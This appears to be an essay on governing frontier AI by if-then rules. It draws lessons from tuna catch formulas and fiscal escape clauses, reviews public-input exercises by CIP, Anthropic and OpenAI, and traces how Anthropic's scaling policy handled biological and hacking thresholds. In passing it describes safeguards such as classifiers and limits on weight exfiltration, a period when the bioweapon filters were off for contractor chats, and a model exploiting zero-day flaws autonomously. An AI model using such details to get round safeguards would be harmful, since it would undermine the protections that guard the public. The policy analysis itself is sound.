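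In the tuna case, the members only needed a rule that did acceptably well across all the simulated populations, so they didn't have to agree on which population was the true one. If-then commitments appeal to optimists and pessimists about AI for a similar reason, though both sides in the tuna case could see beforehand how the rule would perform if they were wrong.

According to CCSBT, the first formula, adopted in 2011, guided the limits for 2012 to 2020. Its replacement, the Cape Town Procedure of 2019, has this structure:

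new limit = old limit × (1 + A + B) × C.

A depends on how many fish Japanese boats catch for a given effort, and B on the trend in the number of breeding adults. C depends on N, the average number of two-year-old fish in recent years, in millions:

- C = (N/1.0)^1.5 if N is below 1.0
- C = 1 if N is between 1.0 and 2.6
- C = (N/2.6)^0.25 if N is above 2.6

To estimate N, scientists take a tiny tissue sample from young fish and release them. A year later, they sample the catch and look for matching DNA. In 2017 they sampled and released 6,480 fish. The next year they found 67 matches among 11,932 fish in the catch, which gives an estimate of 6,480 × 11,932 / 67, or about 1.15 million.

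Suppose the current limit is 20,000 tonnes and A and B are zero. With 1.3 million young fish, the limit stays the same. If the number drops to 0.9 million, C is about 0.854 and the limit falls to about 17,080 tonnes. At 0.8 million, the formula gives about 14,310 tonnes, but the rule caps any change at 3,000 tonnes, so the new limit is 17,000 tonnes. If the number rises to 3 million, the limit rises only to about 20,730 tonnes.

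The rule deliberately cuts catches more sharply than it raises them. When N is 10 percent below the lower bound, the fleets lose 15 percent of their catch, but when N is 15 percent above the upper bound, they gain less than 4 percent. The exponents therefore reflect a judgement about how much fishing to give up for safety, and the cap reflects another about how much disruption the fleets should bear. Few citizens could choose an exponent of 1.5, but many could say which of two simulated futures they would prefer. Nobody asked citizens to do this for the fishery, because the parties to the agreement were governments.

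Conditions can also arise that a formula's designers never simulated. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* therefore covers "exceptional circumstances", when applying the calculated limit might be highly risky or inappropriate. The drafters acknowledged that they could not list every such circumstance, so they set a procedure instead. Each year, the commission's scientific committee checks whether the data, the fish population or the fishery have moved outside the conditions in which it tested the rule. One warning sign is a measurement outside the range that covered 95 percent of the simulated results. Only the committee judges whether circumstances are exceptional, using evidence reviewed at its own meeting. It then advises the commission, which decides what to do.

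The metarules also restrict the response. If the calculated limit may be too high, it should become a ceiling, and if it may be too low, it can become a floor. Members may not use the procedure for small adjustments. They have regular occasions to change the rule, with a full stock assessment every three years and a review of the rule every six. The commission for Atlantic tuna has a similar provision for bluefin, which requires it to adopt the calculated limits unless its scientists identify exceptional circumstances (ICCAT, 2023).

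The southern bluefin committee has used its procedure several times without overturning a calculated limit. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young fish, a result at the edge of the range used in testing. Simulations had shown that the rule could cope with such years, so the committee kept the limit and asked for more analysis. In 2025, budget cuts disrupted the genetic tagging. CCSBT's *Chairman’s report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) records that the committee declared the disruption exceptional, kept its recommended limits and urged the members to restore the programme. An unusually high catch rate led to another such finding in 2026. The members kept the calculated limit, though the high rate could have been used to justify a larger catch.

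The tuna's breeding stock grew from 10 percent of its initial level in 2009 to 20 percent in the 2020 assessment and 23 percent in the 2023 one. In 2026 CCSBT put it at 28 percent, with a range of 21 to 37, and expected to meet the 2035 target by 2028. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) records a total catch limit of 20,647 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026. The limit will rise to 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, the largest increase the rule permits. In Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025), Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts called the procedure the "gold standard" for tuna.

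The rule probably accounts for only part of the recovery, because the stock reached its low point two years before the commission adopted the first formula, and nobody can observe how the same fishery would have fared without one. The rule also left a major dispute unsettled. Mongabay reports that in 2025 countries agreed on the total catch but still fought over their shares. Statisticians also have to maintain the data constantly. As the Japanese fleet has concentrated on fewer places and seasons, they have had to fill larger gaps in the catch figures, and in 2020 they traced one suspiciously high value to how their models filled those gaps.

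### Budget rules and their escape clauses

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Countries adopt such rules mainly because governments are tempted to borrow now and leave their successors to repay the debt. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most rules now include an escape clause for wars, disasters or deep recessions.

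*Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), also written for the IMF, reports that compliance with fiscal rules averages about 60 percent across countries. Even in the fairly normal years between 2009 and 2019, about 20 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits, and about 60 percent of advanced economies broke their debt rules. These figures are approximate, because countries define debt differently and some limits bind only at a future date.

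Fiscal rules have failed even when they were clearly worded. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, for example, counts an EU country as meeting the deficit rule if its deficit is no more than 3 percent of GDP, or exceeds that by at most half a percentage point in a single year. Anyone with the national accounts can check this. But the government that must obey the rule also writes the budget, and Alonso and colleagues found that fewer than 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules had a fiscal council, an independent, nonpartisan body that monitors the result.

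In 2020, about 50 countries activated escape clauses in their fiscal rules or suspended the rules, which let them spend heavily at once, as intended. Returning to the rules was harder. Clauses were still active in 36 countries in 2023 and in ten in 2024. Five years after the pandemic began, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of emerging ones were still over their deficit limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP. Alonso and colleagues estimate that a typical excess deficit takes four to five years to fade, while excess debt persists for more than ten. Many clauses set conditions for suspending the rule but did not require a published plan for returning to it.

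More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules revised them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half of the countries studied loosened their targets. Under the European tracker's debt rule, a country with debt of 120 percent of GDP had to cut it by about 3 percentage points a year until 2024 to count as compliant. Since 2025, a cut of 1 point has been enough. The old pace may have been unrealistic, and a looser rule that governments follow could be better than a strict one they ignore. But Acalin and colleagues found that revisions often did not improve compliance once the escape clauses had expired.

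Fiscal rules seem to work better when they include a correction mechanism, which specifies in advance what the government must do after breaking a limit. When countries adopted a mechanism with triggers set beforehand, the extra interest that lenders charged them fell by about 0.3 percentage points after six months and 0.75 after a year, relative to a comparison group. This shows that investors found the rules more believable, but it doesn't show whether governments kept them. Advanced economies with stronger rules tend to overshoot their deficit limits by less, but this may be because countries that care about discipline write stronger rules.

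Strict application of rules has critics too. In March 2026, the European Fiscal Board complained that the European Commission was judging national budgets too mechanically and neglecting wider economic conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*.

### How frontier AI compares

The tuna rule had a measurable trigger and an agreed way to set it aside. It was rehearsed before adoption and used often on similar cases. Ventilator plans had scores that doctors could calculate, but the plans were rarely used and almost never rehearsed. Fiscal rules have clear numbers and apply every year, yet governments often ignore them, so a measurable trigger isn't enough.

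The triggers for rules on frontier AI are only partly measurable. Evaluations produce numbers, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, but a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level is described in words, and people must judge whether the test results meet it. The tuna commission avoids most disputes over such judgments by fixing the data and the method of analysis along with the formula. AI developers could do some of this by naming the tests and the passing scores in the rule. But once models get nearly everything right on a test, it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Catch figures similarly became harder to interpret when the fleet changed how it fished.

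Major AI developers release models more often than the tuna commission sets limits, so they have many chances to learn from using a rule. But successive models differ in what they can do, while the tuna rule deals with the same species each time, so experience with one release is a weaker guide to the next.

AI rule-making has most to gain from rehearsing rules before they take effect. A full management strategy evaluation is out of reach because nobody can model how AI capabilities lead to harm as well as a fish population can be simulated. But a developer could apply a proposed rule to the evidence it had about each of its past models. Citizens could then see which releases the rule would have delayed, for how long, and which dangers it would have missed. This exercise would cover only abilities that have already appeared, but it would give an assembly far more information than the Maryland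 participants had, and disabled people's organisations or their equivalents could object before the rule was in force.

An agreed exit is the easiest of these features to copy because it needs no new science. Some AI safety frameworks have escape clauses. The tuna and budget cases suggest that such a clause should specify who determines that circumstances are exceptional, how far the response may go, and when and how the rule comes back into force. The body that determines whether circumstances are exceptional should not be the one that benefits from that finding. The tuna commission separates these roles only partly, since governments with fishing fleets still make the final decision, but they do so after their scientists have advised them on the record.

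The tuna rule also left room to correct mistakes, an advantage that AI developers can't fully reproduce. If a catch limit turns out to be too high, regulators can lower it three years later, usually with most of the fish still there. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. A release rule could still borrow the tuna rule's small steps, for instance by opening a model to a limited group of users first and widening access only as evidence comes in.

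## What has the public been asked to decide about AI rules?

Maryland's forums asked ordinary people about choices that anyone writing a ventilator plan has to make. The main public exercises on AI have asked less directly about rules. Most have asked which risks matter or how a chatbot should answer awkward questions, and in most, people gave their opinions without hearing anyone else's reasons.

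### The experiments of 2023

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which designs ways for the public to influence new technology, asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. According to CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), a website showed participants two statements at a time, let them vote for one, and ranked all the statements by their wins and losses. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the five most popular. The most popular was a warning against relying too much on systems that people don't understand.

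CIP wanted to know which risks companies should build tests for, but voters cared more about who would keep AI under control than about any single danger. When CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance came first. Misuse came fourth, and the category that includes AI "taking over" came sixth.

CIP concluded that people want regulation, which is plausible, but the method can't show how much of it they want. A vote between two statements shows which one a person prefers, but not whether they agree with either. No number of these votes would show how much misuse people would accept in return for a useful product. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI. This was reasonable because the exercise was about designing tests, but if it had been about releasing models, removing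 that statement would have excluded one of the possible answers.

Only six of the 1,000 participants discussed the results with OpenAI, which had agreed beforehand to attend a roundtable and respond to the report. CIP recruited the six from the first few volunteers, after checking in short conversations that they were interested and available. One compared ChatGPT to GPS, which had stopped people memorising routes, and worried about losing the ability to think independently. In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed work it was already doing, but it did not commit to any new rule.

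Later that year, CIP and Anthropic let the public write rules for a model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, then uses them to compare pairs of answers, and Anthropic uses the comparisons in further training. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to vote on possible principles and propose new ones. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis does not let people reply to each other, so participants again gave opinions without deliberating.

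The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions to a model and kept those with support across opinion groups. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics.

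The experiment showed that a developer can turn public statements into a working model within months, but it had little effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, about disability, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They deliberated in small online groups about how chatbots should answer and how they should relate to their users. In 2025 the lab announced a forum with several companies, including Meta, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Both forums dealt with how AI products should behave, not with how dangerous a model may be before a company has to withhold it.

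### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI has probably gone furthest in connecting public opinion to a rule it uses. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and its models' behaviour. It said the early results had influenced parts of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in detail a larger attempt that followed in August.

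The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, rather than asking them to read the Model Spec, which is long. Each prompt came with four possible answers. OpenAI generated three to cover a range of realistic views and took the fourth from GPT-4o, one of its models at the time. Participants ranked the four answers and gave their reasons. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the answers, and wrote some of their own.

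To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, read the Model Spec and rank the same four answers as the Spec seemed to require. The main results used GPT-5 Thinking. On average, people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty and fairness. People disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

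Suppose a participant ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the ranker puts them in the order B, A, C, D. The two rankings differ on one of the six pairs of answers, so they agree on 83 percent of the pairs. A random order would agree on half, on average. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, 80 percent agreement means the typical disagreement was about as large as this one. But the two rankings in the example put different answers first, which matters because a chatbot usually gives only one answer.

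The figure may also overstate the public's agreement with the Spec itself. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data about human preferences, and acknowledged that this probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Such a ranker may match people's preferences even where the text is vague, as it often is. One of OpenAI's own examples is a sentence saying that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which different readers could use to produce quite different rankings. The study therefore measured agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with a different ranker.

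#### How disagreements became proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements between people and the ranker and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under each proposed text, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. One version of this process handled large batches of conversations and another handled one conversation at a time, and both produced many of the same proposals.

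In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A model then assessed whether the participants' written reasons supported, opposed or were irrelevant to each change. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read every response if there are many more participants.

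Both methods require inferring a general rule from particular answers. Someone who prefers a blunt reply to a question about a conspiracy theory may want bluntness about all false beliefs, or only about dangerous ones, or may have found that reply better written. OpenAI conceded that this inference was "not an exact science" and that the only real check would be to ask people about the proposed change and its effects.

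Participants in OpenAI's study never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. This is the study's most serious weakness as a way of making rules. Members of an assembly can object if a drafter misunderstands them. In this study, OpenAI chose the questions, a model or an employee inferred the rule, and the company decided whether to adopt it.

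#### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications, where the participants' wishes fitted the Spec's existing principles, and changes of principle, where they did not. It warned that it was less likely to change rules with high authority in the Spec. The research team then took the proposals through internal review, where reviewers weighed them against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends.

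Two commercial summaries of the results, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), both report that OpenAI adopted a change concerning political content for a general audience. Both also report that the two main requests OpenAI turned down or postponed were for political content tailored to particular people and for erotica for consenting adults.

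The adopted change reached the published rules. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. But the 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which predates the study, already allowed general persuasive content for or against a specific politician under the same condition. OwnYourAI omits those words from its "before" text, which makes the change look larger than it was.

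In the examples from both versions, the model can write a persuasive speech for an election candidate but refuses to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In the October version, it also offers to draft a letter that doesn't target anyone. The public's input here clarified the wording about something the model could already do.

OpenAI had the final say, which is clearest where it refused what participants wanted. Many wanted more tailored political content, but according to OwnYourAI, OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual political targeting on a large scale. That concern is reasonable. One persuasive letter is a convenience to the person who asks for it, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people has to consider what happens if campaigns request letters for every voter. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had designed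 the study to reveal individual preferences about specific prompts, without necessarily considering such effects on society.

The refusal therefore didn't overrule a considered public judgement, because the participants had only judged each answer in isolation. On erotica, for instance, they did not have to weigh the freedom of adults against the safety of children or the danger of emotional dependence. The study can't show whether they would have changed their minds after a discussion, as about half of the Maryland participants did on the question of moving ventilators between patients, or would have listened to OpenAI's argument about targeting and rejected it.

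OpenAI postponed the request for erotica because it wanted more research and product work on safeguards. The company already had the idea in mind. The April version of the Model Spec mentions that OpenAI was exploring a "grown-up mode", which many users and developers had supported after the first version came out in May 2024. The October version still allowed erotica only in special contexts, such as education or medicine.

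The study's other limits matter less in a first trial than they would in a regular procedure. A thousand people are few for a rule meant for the whole world, and most of the world was excluded because participants had to read English. OpenAI looked for shared preferences, so it left aside disagreements among participants, including those between cultures. It also admitted that people may find it hard to accept the result of such a heavily automated process. Using a model to interpret the rules for its successors raises other difficulties.

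OpenAI still makes the final decision about its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Changes regularly come from public feedback, as well as from problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to achieve within about three months. A slow public process would therefore have to concentrate on the underlying principles, because much of the detail may have changed by the time an assembly reported.

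### Asking about thresholds

The Model Spec contains only some of OpenAI's standing rules. The company's rules on severe risks are in its Preparedness Framework, and thresholds of that kind have had much less public attention. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what such thresholds should be like and who should set them. The research team came from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

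Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. About a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies, and the rest came mainly from universities, government and civil society. Each expert rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They answered the questionnaire separately, without discussing it with each other.

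On the question of who should decide, the experts clearly rejected leaving it to the companies. The average was −1.43 for thresholds set by AI companies alone and −0.42 for thresholds set by governments alone. They favoured panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected, with an average of 1.08. They were also asked whose input the panels or other bodies should use:

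| Source of input | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The public came last, though the experts still mildly favoured hearing from it. Some worried that people without technical knowledge could contribute little. This is a fair objection to asking citizens how to test a model for skill in biology, but a much weaker objection to asking them how much risk to accept.

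The experts had no better method for answering that second question. They gave only lukewarm support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other dangerous industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from the dangers people put up with in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). The survey did not include a statement about having people study the matter and then asking them what risk they would accept.

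Experts were also neutral on average (0.00) about a strict rule that a company may not release a model if it exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they thought nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They were much more supportive (1.49) of examining a model further before release if it exceeds a threshold. An assembly that set a risk threshold might assume it had set a firm limit, while the experts applying it treated it as a reason to investigate further.

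Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation, which ran on an OECD website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could log in and answer six open questions, but only 45 people did, and at least three of them also took the expert survey. The organisers advertised it on the OECD's site, by email and on LinkedIn. Together, the respondents recommended 37 academic papers, and 11 people cited the same one on risk thresholds for AI. They were evidently not typical members of the public. They wrote comments and did not deliberate, though some of the comments were useful. One respondent objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

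### From a tolerated risk to a test result

That objection concerns the step at which public judgement has to be combined with technical evidence. Aviation has dealt with this step for decades. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports from a workshop at the AI Action Summit, notes that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Participants, who included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, pointed out that frontier AI has little history of accidents to learn from and too many uses to list. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds. Several participants said that it was difficult to translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold.

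Suppose an assembly decides to tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that somebody kills at least a thousand people with a biological weapon, and experts estimate that the risk without AI is 1 in 50,000. The assembly's limit would then allow AI to raise the risk to five times what it would be without AI.

To use this limit, the experts need a picture of how such an attack happens. In the simplest one,

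yearly risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose there is one serious attempt every 50 years, or 0.02 a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The baseline chance of a successful attempt is then 1 in 50,000 a year. If a model helps every attacker without adding new ones, it may raise each attempt's chance of success to 5 in 1,000. If it also doubles the number of attempts, it may raise that chance only to 2.5 in 1,000.

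Safeguards change the limit again. Let c be the share of attackers who get past them and u the factor by which the model improves those attackers' chances. With the number of attempts unchanged, the limit is

(1 − c) + c × u ≤ 5.

If all the attackers get help, u can be at most 5. If safeguards stop three-quarters of them, c is 0.25 and u can be as high as 17. A developer that trusts its safeguards can therefore release a much more capable model under the same risk threshold. If the safeguards turn out to be weak, the developer will have exceeded the risk the public agreed to.

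Next the experts have to turn the capability threshold into a test. Even with a harmless substitute for the weapon, they would need about 3,000 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 5 in 1,000. Testing parts of the task is more practical. Suppose an attack takes five independent steps and an unaided novice has a 25 percent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. If the model raises the chance at each step to 34.5 percent, the overall chance rises to about 4.9 in 1,000, almost at the limit.

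In this example, raising the chance of success at each of the five steps from 25 to 34.5 percent is enough to produce the whole fivefold increase. If four of the steps were easy and only the fifth were a real obstacle, a model could help a great deal with the easy steps without adding much danger, and the test should concentrate on the fifth. Experts who disagree about how attacks work would therefore set very different passing scores for the same tolerated risk. The wording of biological thresholds also leaves room for disagreement.

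Finally, somebody has to interpret the result. Suppose a trial of one step has 100 volunteers in each group, and 25 percent succeed without the model and 30 percent succeed with it. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the model may not help at all, or it may help more than the limit allows. This result would block the model's release if the rule requires tests to show that a model is under the limit, but not if the rule blocks only models that tests show to be over it.

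The choice between these two rules is a value judgement, although it comes at what looks like the most technical point in the chain. There are others like it:

| Link | What experts can estimate | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk | How much harm an attack could do | Which harms count, and how much risk the benefits justify |
| Allowed increase | The risk without AI | Whether to use a middle or a cautious estimate, and how to share the increase among developers |
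| Capability threshold | How attackers work, and how far a model helps | How far to rely on safeguards that might fail |
| Test | How well a harmless task represents the real one | How large a safety margin to leave |
| Result | The margin of error | Which way to decide when the result is unclear |

The second row can change the limit a lot. If the true risk without AI is 1 in 20,000, AI may at most double it. If it is 1 in 5,000, the world is already above the tolerated level before anyone releases a model. It also matters that developers share the limit, because attackers can choose among their products. The fivefold limit leaves room for an extra risk of 1 in 12,500 a year from all AI models together. If five developers split it equally and the risks add up, each may add 1 in 62,500, an increase of 80 percent over the baseline instead of 400 percent. A company that applied the full fivefold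 limit to its own model would be using the other companies' shares.

Participants at the OECD's workshop recognised that thresholds are full of value judgements and warned that expressing a threshold as a number can hide them. The example suggests that a public body should do more than choose the number. It could also say which way to decide in doubtful cases and how cautious the estimates should be, neither of which requires knowledge of biology. The experts could then try two or three finished tests on past models and ask the citizens whether this was what they meant. OpenAI did not go back to participants in this way in its study of the Model Spec. Doing so would matter more here because there are more steps between a person's opinion and the final rule.

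None of the exercises described above asked the public to deliberate on a release criterion. CIP's voters ranked concerns. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies considered what a model should say, and Meta's forum did involve deliberation, but on a similar subject. The OECD consultation came closest, with a question about what to require of systems that exceed a threshold. Fifteen respondents wanted continuous monitoring and testing, 13 wanted accountability or liability, and 5 wanted outside evaluation through licensing or certification. But the 45 respondents were mostly well-informed volunteers who wrote separately, which does not replace deliberation in an assembly, and they had no particular criterion to accept, reject or rewrite.

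## Did the rules foresee the capabilities that arrived?

No assembly has yet written a release criterion for AI, so the evidence on how well people can write such rules in advance comes from companies and legislators. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a computer. A useful rule had to name the dangerous ability, describe it so that testers could recognise it, and specify what the developer must then do. Drafters usually named the right dangers but rarely got all three parts right.

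### Biology: a danger everyone expected

Drafters foresaw the danger of biological weapons more clearly than any other. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crossed a threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic then had to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If tests were inconclusive and Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

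The first real case involved this kind of doubt. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be below the threshold, but had warned that the next ones might not be. The new protections included classifiers, which are separate models that monitor questions and answers and block material on making weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which make up a very large file.

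The protections were deliberately narrow, meant to block help with a whole weapons project rather than single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic kept the option of removing them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, but passing doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic therefore couldn't make a strong case that the risk was still low, or that it was high.

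To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies were finished. If a developer releases four major models a year and a trial takes six months, the results will describe a model two generations old.

Fourteen months before Anthropic described this problem, Karnofsky (2024) warned in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that easy tests would stop being informative as models improved. He proposed that developers define "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run within about a year, and design cheaper tests around them. The wet-lab trial was a step in this direction, but it revealed a weakness in the proposal. More realistic tests generally take longer, and models keep changing in the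 meantime.

The precautionary approach let Anthropic protect its models without first resolving the ambiguity. It was less useful for persuading anyone else, since a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors to pay for safeguards. The protection also had a large gap. The classifiers did not run on exchanges with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

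#### Rewriting the threshold for novel weapons

The RSP also had a higher threshold, for models that help skilled teams develop new weapons. By early 2026, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" such a team create and use a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and conceded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description because they make experts more productive in general.

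Anthropic therefore applied the standard it had intended, roughly the help a team would get from constant access to a world-leading expert, and the model did not meet it. Experts who tested the model praised its knowledge of published research but found that it over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. In a related trial, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical shortcomings.

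On 26 May, Anthropic revised the definition to match what it had intended. Under the new definition, which is also in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of such weapons. This means that a well-resourced team using the model could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that halves the time needed by a team that already has such a specialist, but is of little use to a team without one, would probably have crossed the old threshold but wouldn't cross the new one.

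The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that scenario. The old threshold did need changing, because many models had already met it and it couldn't identify the dangerous ones. But the new definition did not make the judgement easier. About two weeks later, Anthropic decided that its next model of this class, Mythos 5, was below the threshold, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

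Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence, pointed out that this conclusion depended mostly on evaluations by people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

### Hacking: a danger that dropped out of the rules

The May 2025 version of the RSP had no threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations separately, as an ability that needed investigation, and gave the example of discovering new "zero-day" exploits, which attack software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. Anthropic explained that it could not yet say where the threshold should be or which safeguards it should trigger, partly because defenders might benefit from the same abilities. It promised to keep assessing the risk and to consider tiered access or phased release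 for models with advanced hacking skills.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed even these references. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that the company may have come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

On the same day, Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos Preview. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the general public, largely because of these skills. It gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to security work. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the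 system card that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

In May 2025, Anthropic's rules described both the danger and a suitable response, but Anthropic later removed both, just before it needed them. The dates don't show that Anthropic knew, when it finished rewriting the rules, what Mythos Preview could do.

The omission may not have mattered, since Anthropic held the model back anyway. thezvi expects that if a model is obviously risky in a way a threshold was meant to capture, leading developers will probably act as if it had crossed, even if the rule's wording doesn't cover it. He also expects them to find a way around the rule when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless. This is reassuring about the companies' judgement, but it suggests that the written rules had little effect on the outcome.

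Without a rule, outsiders also couldn't tell when the restriction should end. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. It offered a version of the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, called Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The RSP contained no such threshold for hacking, and version 3.4, published in July, didn't add one. The release may have been justified, but nobody could check it against a condition set in April or earlier.

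Whether hacking belongs in a policy on catastrophic risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and Anthropic uses two definitions. In the RSP, it means harms such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. In Anthropic's framework for complying with regulations, it includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, according to Karnofsky. That is ten times the framework's financial threshold, but the attack did not destabilise the world. Leaving hacking out of the RSP is therefore partly a judgement about how much harm a society should tolerate before strict rules apply. An assembly could have helped make that judgement without predicting what any model would be able to do.

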